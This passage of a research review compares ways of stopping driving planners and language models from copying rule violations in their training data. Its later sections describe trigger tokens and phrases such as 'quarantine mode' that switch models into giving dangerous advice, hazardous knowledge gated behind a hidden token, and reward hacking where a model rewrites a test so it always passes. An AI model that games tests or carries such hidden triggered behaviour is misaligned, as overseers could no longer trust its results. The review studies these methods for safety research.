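This fault doesn't explain the 12,576 scenes in the audit. Guo and colleagues did the calculation two other ways and got identical human scores in all 103,288 scenes, and no simulated human path strayed more than 5.53 meters from the recorded one. They did find that the labels depend on the computer that generates them. When they regenerated labels for 4,992 scenes on a newer Intel processor, no scene completely matched the published file, and about half the values differed in the median scene. The mismatch arose because a math library had selected different code for the newer chip. Anyone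 using such a program to check rules should first test whether it gives the same answers on another machine.

A driver can also pass every check and still teach a policy to drive badly. Guo and colleagues cite an experiment in the CARLA simulator in which researchers changed how the expert braked for pedestrians. The expert hit pedestrians at the same rate as before, but policies trained on the new demonstrations hit about a quarter as many. Counting the expert's collisions would not have revealed the problem with its original braking.

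## Experiments that make driving planners follow traffic rules

Plan-R1 kept to the speed limit in the nuPlan scene where two other planners copied the driver's speeding. It first learned to imitate human driving, and Tang and colleagues then trained it with rewards that a program calculates from written rules. This directly tests whether an explicit constraint can remove rule violations learned through imitation.

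### Rewards after cloning

Plan-R1 builds a path out of half-second movements, choosing each from a list of 1,024. The first stage is behavior cloning on a million samples from nuPlan. In the second stage, the planner proposes four paths for each of 100,000 scenes, while a frozen copy of the clone drives the surrounding cars so that they react to what the planner does. A program scores each step of a path as

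$$R = S\times\frac{5\,r_{\text{gap}}+2\,r_{\text{comfort}}+2\,r_{\text{speed}}+r_{\text{progress}}}{10}$$

where $S$ is 0 if the car hits something or leaves the road and 1 otherwise. The other terms lie between 0 and 1. The first is 1 if the car stays far enough, in time, from a collision, and the speed term falls as the path goes further over the limit.

Training also penalizes KL divergence from the clone. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, too weak a penalty let the planner move too far from the clone and generalize worse, while too strong a penalty kept training from removing the planner's unsafe behavior.

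The table gives closed-loop scores out of 100 for the clone, two versions of the reward training, and two planners trained with part of the reward missing.

| Version | Speed limit | Avoiding collisions | Staying on the road | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 96.57 | 94.83 | 94.64 | 91.64 | 85.61 |
| Standard algorithm (GRPO) | 99.65 | 93.87 | 96.93 | 94.11 | 88.65 |
| Modified algorithm (Plan-R1) | 99.45 | 97.32 | 97.32 | 91.94 | 91.23 |
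| Plan-R1 without the speed reward | 92.29 | 94.83 | 98.47 | 98.02 | 90.04 |
| Plan-R1 without the progress reward | 99.69 | 97.70 | 98.85 | 68.95 | 80.01 |

Plan-R1 scored 96.57 out of 100 on keeping to the speed limit, which closed 84% of the gap between the clone's score and a perfect one. The score depends on how much a car speeds as well as how often, so 96.57 doesn't mean that 3.43% of trips broke the limit. Progress didn't fall, and comfort stayed at 99.62. In tests with reacting traffic, doubling the clone's size raised the overall score from 82.81 to 84.94, while reward training raised it to 90.04.

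The standard algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), also fixed the speeding but made collisions slightly more common. GRPO scores each proposed path by taking its reward, subtracting the average reward of the paths proposed for the same scene, and dividing by their standard deviation. Because of the division, scenes where the choice of path matters a lot can count about as much as scenes where it matters little.

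The reward formula gives collisions absolute priority, but normalizing the rewards within each group of paths removes most of that priority. Suppose, to simplify, that each path gets a single reward. In one scene, four safe paths earn 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96. In another, three paths earn 0.90 and the fourth hits a car and earns 0. The crash is 0.675 below its group's average, while the best safe path in the first scene is only 0.03 above its own. Dividing by the groups' standard deviations, 0.39 and 0.022, gives the crash a score of −1.73 and the best safe path +1.34, so training pushes the planner away from a crash only a little harder than it pushes it toward a slightly smoother ride. After cloning, nearly 80% of the groups contained no safety violation, so comfort, speed and progress dominated the training.

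Tang and colleagues kept the subtraction but divided every group by the same constant, 0.1. In the example, the crash now scores −6.75 and the best safe path +0.3. They report that this lowered the share of groups with a safety violation from 6.7% to 4.7%, and the collision score rose from 93.87 to 97.32. The spacing of the scores in the table implies about 260 test scenes, so GRPO's drop of 0.96 points amounts to two or three scenes and could be chance. The later gain of 3.45 points amounts to about nine scenes, so it is less likely to be chance.

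The planner trained without the speed reward sped more than the clone did and made more progress. Rewarding progress encouraged a violation that saves time, as the request for fast crossings did at the stop sign. The main lesson I draw is that reward training removes the violations that the reward penalizes and may increase the others. Plan-R1's reward has no term for red lights or stop signs, and Tang and colleagues don't report how often the planner ran them. Without the progress reward, the planner obeyed nearly every rule, largely by staying where it was.

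Tang and colleagues report the human drivers' overall score on these scenes but not their speed score, so we can't tell how much of the clone's speeding was copied from them. They also conclude that Plan-R1 still drives like a person, but they don't measure how far its paths depart from human ones. The gains were smaller in unusual situations. On 335 scenes with changes such as added obstacles or different goals, Plan-R1 scored 56.64, slightly below PLUTO's 57.74.

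### Rules inside the imitation loss

Engineers can also train a planner on demonstrations and rules at the same time, rather than cloning first and adding rules later. BC-SAC, a method from 2023, does this by combining a cloning loss with a reinforcement learning loss. Tang and colleagues object that such methods keep pulling the planner back toward the demonstrations, including the bad ones. The objection is reasonable, but it also applies, to a different degree, to Plan-R1, whose KL penalty pulls the planner toward a clone of the same demonstrations.

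In an older experiment, Acerbo, Alirezaei and colleagues (2021) recorded one person driving a 29-kilometer route and trained a small network to follow the car ahead (*Safe Imitation Learning on Real-Life Highway Data for Human-like Autonomous Driving*). They built fixed limits into the loss by adding a very large penalty for any planned path that crossed a lane line or reached that car. In a simulated copy of one recorded maneuver, a planner trained only to imitate drifted out of its lane within seconds, while the constrained planner stayed in its lane.

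This failure was drift, since nothing suggests that the driver had been leaving the lane. The penalty also did not cover speed limits, so the planner could copy the driver's speed. It did not guarantee compliance even with the two rules it covered. In several artificial tests with a slow car ahead, the constrained planner came within one second of a collision.

### Showing a planner the signs

Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026), in *TrafficSignBench*, added 34 traffic signs to the MetaDrive simulator, each with a program that detects violations, and placed them on street layouts from Moscow. They designed the scenes so that obeying a sign takes a deliberate decision. For example, when a sign closes a road, that road is the shortest way to the destination, and when the planner has to give way, a line of cars sets off just as it arrives.

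In 5,800 test scenes, each of the eight standard planners both obeyed the sign and reached its destination between 2.9% and 9.0% of the time. PlanT-2, a planner trained by imitation, scored 5.9%.

These failures are not evidence that PlanT-2 inherited violations from its demonstrators. The signs never appeared in its training, and it had no input that could represent them, so it would have failed even if every demonstrator had obeyed the traffic rules.

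To teach PlanT-2 the signs, Smirnova and colleagues first built rule-following demonstrators. They added hard-coded rules to the eight standard planners, such as braking hard before a stop line, and gave them full knowledge of the sign being tested. They ran all eight on each of 23,200 training scenes and kept a run only if it obeyed the sign and reached the destination. From these they chose up to two per scene for speed and comfort, which left 36,828 trajectories. They then gave PlanT-2 the signs as extra inputs and trained it only on these trajectories.

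This is filtering under nearly ideal conditions. The program that checks the demonstrations also defines what counts as a violation, and a demonstrator that failed could try again under new conditions until it succeeded, which is impossible with archived recordings of drivers.

| Version of PlanT-2 | Obeys and arrives | Arrives | Collides | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.9% | 56.1% | 43.3% | 208.4 |
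| With hard-coded rules, no retraining | 67.3% | 70.7% | 28.5% | 156.1 |
| Fine-tuned on checked trajectories | 72.3% | 74.8% | 12.0% | 99.9 |

Hard-coded rules alone achieved most of the gain on the same planner, though they needed information about the target rule that the fine-tuned planner had to infer from the sign. The hard-coded rules were better at giving way (82.6% against 57.2%), while fine-tuning was better at getting around obstacles and choosing a legal route.

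The fine-tuned planner was slower. Its efficiency score fell by about half. Smirnova and colleagues don't define this score, but it appears to reflect speed. Some of the lost speed was surely worth giving up, because the original planner collided in 43.3% of episodes.

The fine-tuned planner broke the sign's rule in only 198 of its 5,800 episodes (3.4%). In another 1,430 (24.7%), it obeyed the sign but never reached the destination. It obeyed one routing sign every time but reached the destination in only 36% of those episodes, because it often crashed or left the road on the legal route. Compliance doesn't seem to have reduced arrivals overall, since the original planner arrived even less often.

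Smirnova and colleagues replayed 580 of the test scenes with each sign left in place as an unidentified object. The rate at which the planner both obeyed the sign and reached its destination fell from 72.8% to 15.4%, and compliance alone fell from 90.3% to 28.9%. The planner was therefore using the signs and had not just become more cautious. Compliance at one crosswalk sign stayed at 100%, presumably because the planner could still see the road markings and the pedestrians. With the signs identified, compliance was 96.6% over all the episodes but only 90.3% in this tenth of them, a gap too large to be chance in a random sample. Smirnova and colleagues don't explain the gap, though it is small compared with the 61-point fall.

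We can't tell from this experiment how much the filter itself contributed, because fine-tuning also added the sign inputs, gave more weight to the moments when a sign mattered, and changed the speed targets. The paper doesn't report results for a version trained on the demonstrators' unfiltered runs, which would have helped isolate the filter's effect. The scenes also test only one rule at a time, and the simulator identifies each sign for the planner, so the results don't account for misread signs.

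### The Highway Code as a reward

Dagda and colleagues used a reward to correct the clone that sped on icy roads and never slowed for pedestrians with priority. The reward uses the three Highway Code provisions, written as logical rules, on safe speed, following distance and priority for vulnerable road users. For each image, the model proposes four actions, and a simple model of the car's motion predicts where each would lead a moment later. An action scores +1 for each applicable rule it satisfies and −1 for each it breaks, and these scores are averaged. Training subtracts from this average the squared difference between the action and the demonstrator's.

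The best of three training algorithms raised the share of passed checks from 92.9% to 97.6%, cutting violations by about two thirds. The average hides large differences between the rules:

- On icy roads, safe-speed compliance rose from 43.6% to 100%.
- In scenes where the car had to give way, compliance rose from zero to 100% with the best algorithm and to between 86% and 90% with the other two.
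- Following distance hardly improved. The clone had complied in 75% to 87% of cases, depending on conditions, and training added only two to four percentage points.

Following distance is probably harder than speed on ice because it depends on what the car ahead does next, and a reward that covers only the next moment gives little guidance about that. The car controls its own speed almost entirely.

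The best algorithm, Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, and Tang and colleagues say it inspired their own change. Its advantage in yielding fits their account of how that division weakens rare but important signals. But Dr. GRPO also dropped the penalty for moving away from the clone, so either change could explain the advantage. The three algorithms' overall pass rates differed by no more than their margins of error.

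Compliance came with more braking. When driving straight, the model trained with Dr. GRPO braked 38.7% of the time, compared with about 30% for the other two algorithms, and accelerated 4% of the time, compared with about 10%. Dagda and colleagues don't give the clone's figures, so we don't know how much braking the rules added in total. We also don't know how the extra braking affected the car's progress, because neither the reward nor the test measures it.

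Stronger reasons for caution about the gains are that the test was open-loop, on about 3,600 recorded images, and that the checks used to score it also supplied the reward. If a rule is badly written, a model that learns to satisfy it will get a good score for the wrong behavior. The yielding rule, for example, checks for the start of the required deceleration, so a car that begins to slow could pass the check and still fail to stop in time. Results from an independent checker, or from a simulator that counted near misses with pedestrians, would be much more convincing.

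The clone was also a poor copy of the demonstrator before the reward training. During that training, its average throttle error fell from 47% to 19% and its steering error from 19% to 5%. The reward training ran for 15 more passes and penalized departures from the demonstrator, so some of the improvement may have come from better imitation. A control trained with the imitation penalty but no rules would have shown whether it did.

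Dagda and colleagues retrained the model with each rule left out in turn and concluded that each rule mainly affects the behavior it describes. Their figures for yielding don't fit this conclusion very well. Yielding violations rose from 0% to 6.1% without the yielding rule, but they also rose to 5.4% without the speed rule and to 4.4% without the following-distance rule. Perhaps all three rules promote braking, and the planner yields reliably only when trained with all of them.

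### Adding rules at the moment of decision

Reward training permanently changes the planner, but the rules can instead be applied each time an unchanged clone chooses a path. *RuleFuser* (Patrikar, Veer and colleagues, 2024) does this with a clone trained on human driving from nuPlan. A second program ranks the same candidate paths the clone considers, using seven rules in order of importance. Avoiding collisions and staying on the road come first, followed by obeying traffic lights and speed limits, and then making progress along the route.

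The method combines the two opinions by adding up votes. The rules have a fixed number of votes to distribute among the paths. The clone's votes depend on how closely the scene resembles its training data, so it has many in a familiar scene and few in a strange one. If $\beta_k$ is the number of votes that the rules give to path $k$, and $n_k$ is the number from the clone, the planner picks the path with the largest

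$$\beta_k+n_k$$

Patrikar and colleagues trained the clone in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where people drive on the other side of the road. Adding the rules cut the share of plans that left the road from 0.45% to 0.01% and the share that hit another car from 0.59% to 0.34%, but the average distance from the human driver's path grew from 0.76 to 0.96 meters. The tradeoff was worse in Boston, where collisions barely changed (0.76% to 0.74%) and off-road plans fell from 0.10% to 0.05%, while the distance from the human path rose from 0.41 to 0.70 meters.

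In Boston, the rules alone had a collision rate of 1.12%, which was worse than the clone's. The rule program assumed that other cars would hold a constant speed. Even with correct rules, this bad forecast could lead it to plan to drive too slowly and be hit from behind.

I doubt that this design would remove common inherited violations, because it gives the clone the most weight where the clone has seen the most examples. In the stop sign example, if the clone gives 900 votes to rolling and 100 to stopping, and the rules add 100 votes for stopping, rolling still wins by 900 to 200, and the car rolls every time. The rules would need more than 800 votes to win, and with ten times as many recordings of the same drivers they would need more than 8,000. An engineer can give the rules more votes without retraining, but the planner then drives less like a person everywhere. RuleFuser is better suited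 to violations that come from unfamiliar situations.

The experiment can't confirm or refute this, because Patrikar and colleagues counted only collisions and driving off the road. Their rules included traffic lights and speed limits, but they didn't report compliance with either. The test was also open-loop and used three-second plans.

*TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order. A search program proposes 100 paths that look safe, and a network trained on 1,360 hours of human driving picks the most humanlike. In 268 miles of testing on public roads in Las Vegas, a safety driver took over once every 17.9 miles. DriveIRL, an earlier planner that used the same kind of network with a much cruder list of paths, needed a takeover every 1.4 miles. Takeovers to prevent a traffic-light violation fell from one every 8 miles with DriveIRL to one every 67 with TreeIRL. Tomov and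 colleagues confirmed in simulation that safety drivers sometimes intervene when no crash would have followed, but the difference between the two planners is large.

However, TreeIRL sped more than DriveIRL. In nuPlan simulations, TreeIRL scored 0.20 and DriveIRL 0.12 on a scale where 0 means no speeding. In a more detailed simulator, TreeIRL spent an average of 5.0 seconds of each 30-second run over the limit, compared with 4.4 for DriveIRL and 2.1 for a version of DriveIRL with a collision filter.

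The search program's penalty formula may explain this. It penalizes any gap between the car's speed and the limit, so driving 2 m/s over the limit adds the same penalty as driving 2 m/s under it. The limit is therefore only a target, and a weak one, because collisions are weighted 100 times as heavily. Human habits may also contribute, but the evidence is mixed. Adding the human-trained network to the search reduced speeding in nuPlan but increased it in the other simulator. In any case, a check at the moment of decision enforces only the rules that its designers set as real limits.

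### Asking for a high score

*FlowR2A* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a planner by conditioning on reward. For every training scene, the NAVSIM simulator scores 8,192 candidate paths on collisions, staying on the road, traffic lights, progress and several other measures. The planner learns which paths go with which scores. In use, it is given high scores as input and generates paths to match.

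At first, asking for a higher score made the planner perform worse, because the paths with the best scores often run close to the edge of what is allowed, and a planner that imitates them imprecisely will sometimes cross it. More detailed labels improved the results. Single paths averaged 84.5 out of 100 when the only label was the overall score, 86.7 when the separate measures were added, and 89.4 when the labels also marked the moments at which a path left the road or came close to a collision. A single low score doesn't distinguish a path that hit a car from one that stood still, which may explain the improvement. Finer tags helped Korbak and colleagues' language models in the same way.

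Exact scores caused another problem, because the planner learned to associate each one with a particular path instead of treating it as a measure of the path's quality. Adding a little random noise to the scores during training fixed this and raised the average from 84.8 to 89.4.

FlowR2A chose the best of 60 generated paths and scored 92.8 on the first version of NAVSIM, the highest score in the comparison. It also had the highest score on the second version, 88.9, but its successive plans were less consistent than the other planners'. Its traffic-light score of 99.7 is little evidence that it learned to obey traffic lights, because a baseline that plans from the car's own motion, with no view of the road, scored 99.6.

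These results support conditioning as a way to train a planner, but they provide very little evidence about inherited violations. The labeled examples are thousands of simulated alternatives per scene, and drivers in those scenes did not choose most of them. FlowR2A also has no speed-limit signal, so users can't request a path that keeps to the limit.

### The comparison that is still missing

Plan-R1, RuleFuser, TreeIRL and the highway planner all learned from human driving, and all four added rules through a reward, a penalty, a vote or a search. None of these experiments tested how a planner would drive if the human recordings that broke a rule were removed or given less weight in training. Smirnova and colleagues filtered trajectories generated by programs, and FlowR2A used conditioning on simulated paths. These experiments therefore include no figure comparable to Plan-R1's 99.45 on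 speed for filtering human recordings, reweighting them or conditioning on a violation count.

Such a test looks feasible with nuPlan, because Tang and colleagues have identified speeding in just over a tenth of the training scenes. Researchers could train one clone without those scenes, a second with less weight on them, and a third with a label for speeding, then run all three and Plan-R1 on the same closed-loop test. They would also need the human drivers' speed score on the test scenes to separate copied speeding from other errors.

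In theory, filtering should work much better here than at the stop sign, where it discarded 90% of the data. Even a checker that missed a tenth of the speeding scenes would leave speeding in only about 1% of the remaining ones. The deleted scenes would mostly show open roads, so the clone might drive worse there. But filtering needs no simulator and no model of how other cars react. If filtering brought the speed score close to Plan-R1's, the extra training stage would be hard to justify for speeding alone, though it might still be worthwhile for preventing collisions, which the recordings hardly ever show.

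## Language-model pretraining on text that contains violations

In 2023, language-model researchers ran the kind of comparison that driving research still lacks. A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, when it learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. This is behavior cloning, and the demonstrators are everyone who wrote the text. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) lists some of what a model can pick up from them, including insults, false claims, and private details such as addresses and passwords.

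### Five alternatives to plain imitation

Korbak and colleagues trained small models, each with 124 million parameters, on 3.32 billion tokens. They studied three kinds of violation, each measured automatically. A classifier estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic, a second program counted personal data such as names and phone numbers, and a third counted breaches of PEP 8, the Python style guide. The code models learned from 1.5 million Python files and the others from 1.95 million general documents.

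The experiment compared plain imitation with five alternatives. Filtering dropped documents with poor average scores and repeated the remaining ones to keep the amount of training equal. Conditional training put a good or bad tag before every sentence or line, and the experimenters supplied the good tag when they used the model. Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression gave bad passages less influence on the loss.

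The fifth method, unlikelihood training, imitates good passages as usual but lowers the probability of every token in a bad one. It maximizes

$$\sum_{i\in\text{good}}\log\pi(x^i)+\alpha\sum_{i\in\text{bad}}\sum_j\log\bigl(1-\pi(x^i_j)\bigr)$$

where $x^i$ is a sentence or line given the text before it, $x^i_j$ is its $j$-th token, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. At a stop sign that every driver rolled through, this objective would push the policy away from rolling, which no positive weight can do. It wouldn't indicate what to do instead, though.

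It also penalizes harmless words, because offensive sentences consist mostly of ordinary words. Suppose "the" always follows a certain phrase, 90 times in clean sentences and 10 times in offensive ones. The correct probability for "the" is 1, but training with $\alpha=1$ pushes it toward 90/(90+10), or 0.9, so the model writes something else a tenth of the time.

### What each method removed and what it cost

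To measure violations, Korbak and colleagues had each model write 4,096 short texts and averaged the checker's scores. Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score by 92%, from 0.0141 with plain imitation to 0.0011. These scores are average probabilities from a classifier, so 0.0141 doesn't mean that 1.41% of the texts were offensive.

| Method | Toxicity | Personal data | Python style |
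|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | lowest score | lowest score | second lowest |
| Filtering | second lowest | second lowest | lowest score |
| Unlikelihood | large reduction | slight reduction | slight reduction |
| Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression | slight reduction | slight reduction | slight reduction |

Conditional training also preserved general ability best on the two tasks with ordinary text. It slightly beat plain imitation at predicting the last word of a passage. On the same test, unlikelihood training matched plain imitation after training against personal data but did very badly after training against toxicity, perhaps because it had penalized so many ordinary words.

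On programming problems, by contrast, the alternatives did worse than plain imitation, and only filtering matched it, when each model had 100 attempts per problem. Yet filtering lost more ability on the code task than any other method when ability was measured by how close a model's output was to that of a much larger model. The programming problems are probably the better measure, because the larger model had itself learned by plain imitation, so a model that writes tidier code will differ from it without being any worse at programming.

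Reweighting's poor results are a little surprising, since in theory it behaves like a filter when the temperature is low enough. Korbak and colleagues chose each method's settings by weighing violations against ability, so they may have passed over lower temperatures. Their results are evidence against using reweighting to balance the two goals, but they don't show that it can't remove violations.

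Korbak and colleagues then attacked the models with prompts that another language model wrote to provoke violations. Over ten rounds, that model built on the prompts that had worked best. Conditional training and filtering generally resisted the attacks best. After ten rounds, conditional training still scored up to ten times better than plain imitation on toxicity and personal data. Unlikelihood training was the most robust method against toxicity but the least robust against leaking personal data. None of the methods stopped the attacks, and scores were still getting worse in the tenth round.

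Introducing the tags earlier in pretraining also lowered the personal-data score. A model trained with tags throughout scored 0.0013. Models that began with plain imitation scored 0.0018 if they got the tags for the second half of training and 0.0023 if they got them only for the last tenth.

Tagging and filtering are hard to compare in this design because the filter accepted or rejected whole documents, while the tags described single sentences or lines. Part of the advantage of conditional training may therefore come from its finer labels. A filter that removed single sentences from the loss would have made the comparison fairer.

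### Why bad text can be useful

As with driving data, a model trained with labels can learn from material that a filter would delete, such as a document with three insults and a good explanation of photosynthesis.

Bad text may also help a model to form a clear concept of what is bad, which later training can then suppress. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this idea. They assume that a model represents each concept as a direction in its internal activations, and they define the entanglement of concept $i$ as

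$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

where $v_i$ is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. If a concept's entanglement is close to 1, suppressing it will also disturb some unrelated concept. In a toy network with more features than dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as its share of the training data grew.

Li and colleagues then trained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse. The table compares a model trained on no forum text with one whose training data was 10% forum text. The toxicity scores run from 0 to 100 and come from a benchmark about minority groups.

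| Later correction | Clean text only | With 10% forum text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Steering means shifting the model's activations away from the toxic direction as it generates text. Weak steering reduced both models' ability to predict ordinary text by about the same amount, so the gap between 36.3 and 16.3 looks like a real benefit of training on forum text. With more than 10% forum text, toxicity under steering rose again.

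The benefit of including the forum text depends entirely on how the model is later corrected. A developer who released the model uncorrected would do better to leave the text out, and including it barely improved the results of supervised fine-tuning. Li and colleagues' adversarial prompts succeeded against both uncorrected models about 80% of the time. Strong steering lowered this rate to 46% for the model trained without the forum text and 38.5% for the model trained with it.

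### Filtering that made refusals weaker

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tested filtering on models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on up to 600 billion tokens. They scored web text for risk from 0 to 5, and their strictest filter kept only text with a score of 0. They also tried adding new text. A language model rewrote moderately risky passages with an explanation of the danger and turned the worst ones into dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request. The team also added essays on why such requests are wrong.

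After pretraining, every model was trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and then trained briefly on school mathematics. The mathematics contained nothing harmful, but such training tends to weaken refusals. Attack success is the share of harmful requests that the final model complied with.

| Pretraining data | Attack success | Average on nine ability tests |
|---|---|---|
| All text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
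| Only text with a risk score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| The same, plus rewritten passages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% | not given |
| The same, plus moral essays | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Filtering alone barely reduced the model's ability but made it easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The five-point rise is modest, but a follow-up by much of the same team supports this finding. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that training only on safe text produced the least safe model before any instruction training. That model also answered only 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for a model trained with the rewritten and added text from the start.

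The large improvements in the table came from adding good demonstrations, which is not one of the four remedies. In the stop-sign example, this would mean hiring careful drivers to record more full stops. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also adds synthetic text to the usual mix, without filtering it, and reports only a marginal effect on ability.

Maini and colleagues got their best result by also scattering a warning token through risky passages during pretraining. When the model was in use, a search program kept several possible continuations and repeatedly discarded the half most likely to lead to the token. Together, the token and the search reduced attack success to about 8%. When they introduced the token only in fine-tuning, attack success after the mathematics training was about 30%, so here too, starting earlier made the protection last longer.

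Sam and colleagues found that the best time to introduce the tags and added text depended on how the model generated text. The search program worked best when both were present from the start of pretraining. With ordinary sampling, the models were usually safest when they trained on safe text alone for the first 20% to 60% of pretraining.

### Habits and knowledge

Filtering reduced violations in Korbak and colleagues' experiment but increased them in Maini and colleagues'. The experiments measured different behavior: Korbak and colleagues mostly measured what a model writes unprompted, which follows the training text closely, while Maini and colleagues measured whether a model refuses harmful requests, which requires recognizing the harm. Most driving policies resemble the unprompted case, because nobody asks the car to break traffic rules. The finding that filtering weakens refusals is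 therefore a poor argument against filtering driving data.

How well filtering works also depends on what it removes. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text related to biological threats made the knowledge hard to restore later, but that filtering protects only weakly against toxicity and compliance with harmful requests. It suggests that this is because these are propensities, which a model can show without precise knowledge. A model trained only on polite text can still form an insult from the words it knows, whereas it can't easily work out a recipe for a pathogen that it has never read. Most inherited violations, including speeding and careless code, seem to be propensities too.

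Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents may avoid some of the harm to later refusal training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) finds that removing tokens about a dangerous subject made it easier to train the model to refuse questions on that subject. Models trained without whole documents learned the task badly and refused ordinary requests. This supports the suspicion that Korbak and colleagues' document filter was a weak form of filtering. However, the result concerns knowledge, and toxicity is a harder case, according to the paper, because toxic words also occur in harmless text.

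### How context can override training

A model trained on mixed text has to guess what kind of writer it is imitating. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, treat its prediction as an average over the possible sources, each weighted by how likely the text so far makes it:

$$\pi(a\mid x)=\sum_s P(s\mid x)\,\pi(a\mid x,s)$$

where $a$ is the next token, $x$ is the text so far, and $s$ is the kind of source. Suppose that hostile writers produced 5% of the training text and use a certain insult 50 times as often as other writers. A prompt that contains the insult raises the probability of a hostile source from 5% to 72%, and the model continues accordingly. Whoever writes the prompt therefore controls much of the model's behavior.

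With a reliable label, the model receives $s$ directly instead of having to guess it. But if the label is a token in the text, later text can still weaken its effect. Castillo and colleagues gave a model with 3 billion parameters a separate input for labels, which the text can't alter, and expanded the labels from good and bad to 844 features of the coming passage. The model resisted adversarial prompts that defeated steering in comparable models. Those tests measured control over text features in general, so they don't show how well the method would suppress a particular violation.

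### Inoculation midtraining

Developers sometimes need data that teach a bad habit along with a useful skill. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare a 120-billion-parameter model for such data. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and the training that turns a model into an assistant. At this stage, they added a new token to the model's vocabulary and trained the model on 300 million tokens of invented documents. The documents describe AI systems that misbehave in a "quarantine" mode, marked by the new token, and behave well everywhere else.

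The experimenters then trained the model on about 18,000 conversations that contained dangerous medical, financial and sports advice, with the token in the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model). They deleted nothing from the advice. In some versions the answers were also in German, capital letters, verse or Shakespearean English, which let the experimenters test whether a harmless habit survived.

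Without the token in the prompt, the model gave bad advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same prompts but no midtraining. The rate of misbehavior on other kinds of questions was 17%, compared with 41%. The writing styles still appeared in normal use, though the capitals and verse appeared less than under inoculation prompting, a simpler method that involves requesting the bad behavior in plain English during training. Inoculation prompting reduced bad advice more and reduced misbehavior on other questions about as much.

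The suppressed behavior was easy to bring back. When the system prompt placed the assistant in "quarantine mode", using the ordinary word rather than the special token, bad advice rose to 51%, slightly above the rate without midtraining. "Simulation mode" raised it to 43% and "sandbox mode" to 38%. None of these prompts had this effect before the model trained on the dangerous advice, so training on that advice must have tied the behavior to related words.

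The method also did not work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model. On a 550-billion-parameter model, it reduced misbehavior on other questions but hardly reduced bad advice. Using six times as many documents made the results worse. Even documents about a mode in which the model constantly talks about baking reduced misbehavior somewhat, so part of the benefit seems to come from having a distinctive label, whatever it means.

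### Token inoculation

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) used a special token to separate hazardous biology from ordinary biology. They continued pretraining finished models on biology papers, putting the token before the roughly 40% of sentences that a program scored as hazardous. They then trained the models to answer hazardous questions when the token was present and refuse the same questions when it was absent. The company that runs the model never supplies the token to the public.

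The table gives a 14-billion-parameter model's results on multiple-choice questions. Unlearning here means RMU, a method that edits the model's internal representations to disrupt hazardous knowledge.

| Method | Hazardous questions correct | General questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Token inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| Refusal training without the token | 1.9% | 47.9% |
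| Unlearning | 22.9% | 72.7% |

Ordinary refusal training suppressed the most hazardous answers, but also answers on harmless subjects. Token inoculation was much more selective, but when models had to write out their answers, the inoculated model still refused 30.1% of questions from a general virology test, along with 87.9% of hazardous questions. The original model refused none of the virology questions. Some other models lost more ability. One with 8 billion parameters fell from 71.9% to 56.2% on general questions.

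Another experiment by Lee and colleagues addresses why labeled bad text might help. They varied the share of correct answers among the hazardous examples that followed the token, from 30% to 100%. Models that kept more hazardous knowledge behind the token were better at refusing hazardous questions without refusing harmless ones. The correlation was moderate (0.54 over 24 runs), but they assigned the shares at random, so it is better evidence than a comparison of models that happened to differ. When they left the pretraining text unmarked, a combined score for safety and ability fell from 0.83 to 0.70.

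Typing the token into a question did not make the model more likely to answer, and the refusal rate rose slightly, from 86.3% to 88.8%. This test was narrower than the one O'Brien and colleagues' model failed, which used ordinary words with a related meaning. Lee and colleagues also do not consider attackers who have the model's weights and could train it further, so the method offers no assurance for models that anyone can download.

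Because the biology papers broke no rule, token inoculation tests whether a label can restrict what a model reveals, not whether it can stop a model from copying misconduct. As with the other labeling methods, the unwanted material stays in the model. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) reach the same conclusion about a related method, which trains a new token and removes it before release, hiding the harmful behavior behind an input that users can't type. When they gave an attacker access to the weights, a search for adversarial prompts recovered much of the behavior in one of three models and some of it in another.

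## Language-model fine-tuning on examples of misconduct

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a language model on a much smaller set of prompts and example responses. This is behavior cloning again, but the demonstrator is often another language model, and a single response can show both a useful skill and a bad habit. Suppose a programming exercise comes with one test, and the recorded answer is a function that returns the value needed to pass the test, whatever the input. A model trained on this answer learns some correct Python, but it also learns to cheat. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task the score is supposed to measure.

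### How a little cheating spreads

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can determine exactly whether a model cheated. The model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It can edit two files, one for the answer and one that contains the test. It can solve the task honestly by writing a correct expression, or cheat by rewriting the test so that it always passes or changing the target to a number it can reach.

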